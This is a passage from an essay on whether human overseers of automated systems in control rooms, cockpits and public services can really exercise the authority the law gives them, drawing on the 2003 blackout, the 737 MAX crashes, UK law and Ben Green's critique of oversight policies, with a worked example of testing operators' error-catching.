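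Another standard, EOP-011, requires plans for shedding load manually, quickly enough to deal with the emergency. The plans must try to spare power lines that serve critical loads, here meaning loads essential to the reliability of the grid itself. A gas plant that fuels a power station may qualify, but a person on a ventilator does not. NERC's standards therefore give the control room authority to cut off some customers to protect the whole system, and leave the choice between a hospital and a housing estate to local lists and other laws.

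Operators who use this authority may fear the consequences for themselves. The blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint inquiry by the two governments calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented it. The inquiry recommended protecting operators who shed load under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation. Without that protection, an operator who cuts off a city has to answer for the visible harm without being able to point to the blackout this prevented.

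In 2003, however, the main problem was not fear but that operators at FirstEnergy, the local company, did not realise how serious the situation was. Their alarm software had failed nearly two hours before the decisive line tripped, so they did not know they needed to shed load, and permission to do so was of little use.

### When authority outlasts control

The same problem is more acute for airline pilots. The law still gives them final authority, but automation now does much of the flying, which has reduced their practical ability to use that authority when something goes wrong.

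The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, are an extreme case. The captain of each aircraft was legally in command throughout, but software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left the software out of the first crew's manual. The second crew knew about it and switched off the motor it was using, as Boeing's procedure instructed. But by then they were flying so fast that they apparently could not turn the backup wheel by hand.

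When the law holds a pilot responsible without checking how much control the pilot had, the pilot can become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a design failure. One proposed remedy is to divide responsibility between the pilots and the technology. This would more accurately reflect who did what, but a program cannot bear blame, so its share would have to go to the manufacturer or the airline. Handing more of the job to the program would also give pilots less practice for situations its designers did not foresee. The alternative is to redesign the cockpit and the training so that pilots regain enough skill and control to match their responsibility.

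A company that names the control room operator as the final authority could either show that the operator can use that authority in an emergency, or name the managers and suppliers who really determine the outcome.

### Being present is not enough

In the United Kingdom, a person's rights can depend on whether a human took part in a decision. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since February 2026 people have had specific safeguards against significant decisions that a machine makes alone using personal data. They can obtain information about the decision, make their case, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. An ambulance service could therefore reduce its patients' rights by adding a dispatcher to the process, if the dispatcher's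 involvement counted as meaningful.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, wrote in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes this passage and adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick is a government scientific adviser but was writing in a personal capacity. Together, the committee's condition and Crick's come close to the first three requirements that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight.

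The committee also criticised technology companies for passing liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which in a control room would often be the supplier or the company rather than the operator. These recommendations are not law. The government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

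British law may already require more than a signature. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the right question. Huq argues that when a public authority relies heavily on an AI recommendation, those steps should include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable. A dispatcher cannot investigate a program's error rate while a patient waits, so the ambulance service would have to do it before using the program. The courts would give the service considerable latitude, since they intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made.

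### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks rules of this kind rest on a mistake. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued roughly as follows:

1. The policies rely on people to catch and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
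3. A human overseer nevertheless makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look safe enough to use.
4. The policies therefore give false reassurance, and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

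The second step is a little too general for control rooms, because people can sometimes correct a machine. Dispatchers in Copenhagen prevented many unnecessary responses by ignoring false alerts. This example still supports Green's proposal, because only a trial could show which kinds of mistake the dispatchers caught.

Defenders of oversight can reply that catching mistakes is only one of its purposes. "Humans in the Loop" (2023), by Rebecca Crootof and two co-authors, lists other roles for the human, such as justifying a decision, slowing it down and being accountable for it. Even an overseer who misses most errors may give the public somebody to question. Like other arguments from accountability, this one requires the overseer to have some control but not good judgement. The operator also need not be the one held accountable. Under Green's proposal, it could be the agency that justified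 the program or the officials who approved it.

A grid still needs an operator on duty who can notice a flood shelter or stop a program that has gone wrong. Weak oversight may also be better than none while stronger institutions are being built. The danger is that a company uses the operator's presence to justify installing a program it could not otherwise defend.

### How could anyone test compliance?

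Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum explain why compliance with human oversight requirements is hard to test in "On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements" (2025). An inspector with a checklist can quickly confirm that there is an override button and that the operator attended a course, but this may reveal little about whether the oversight works. Experiments with real operators reveal more, but they are more expensive and their results depend on the setting. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, and terms like "properly understand" are hard to turn into a measurement.

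Some experiments need not be very large. Suppose a grid company wants to show that its operators catch more than 80 per cent of the program's wrong recommendations. It slips 14 wrong ones into simulated shifts, and the operators catch them all. If their true rate were only 80 per cent and each case were independent, the probability of this result would be

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04

which is below the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the program is wrong once in 100 decisions, the company would have to wait for about 1,400 live decisions to see as many errors. But operators who know that they are in a test may be unusually alert, so the company should spread the errors over many ordinary-looking sessions. It should also repeat the test after a major software update, because operators who had learned the old version's weaknesses may not recognise the new one's.

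The same method could test whether operators notice that a school gym has become a shelter. To check how much weight they give that change, an inspector would need priorities that a council had adopted, and Article 14 does not require such priorities.
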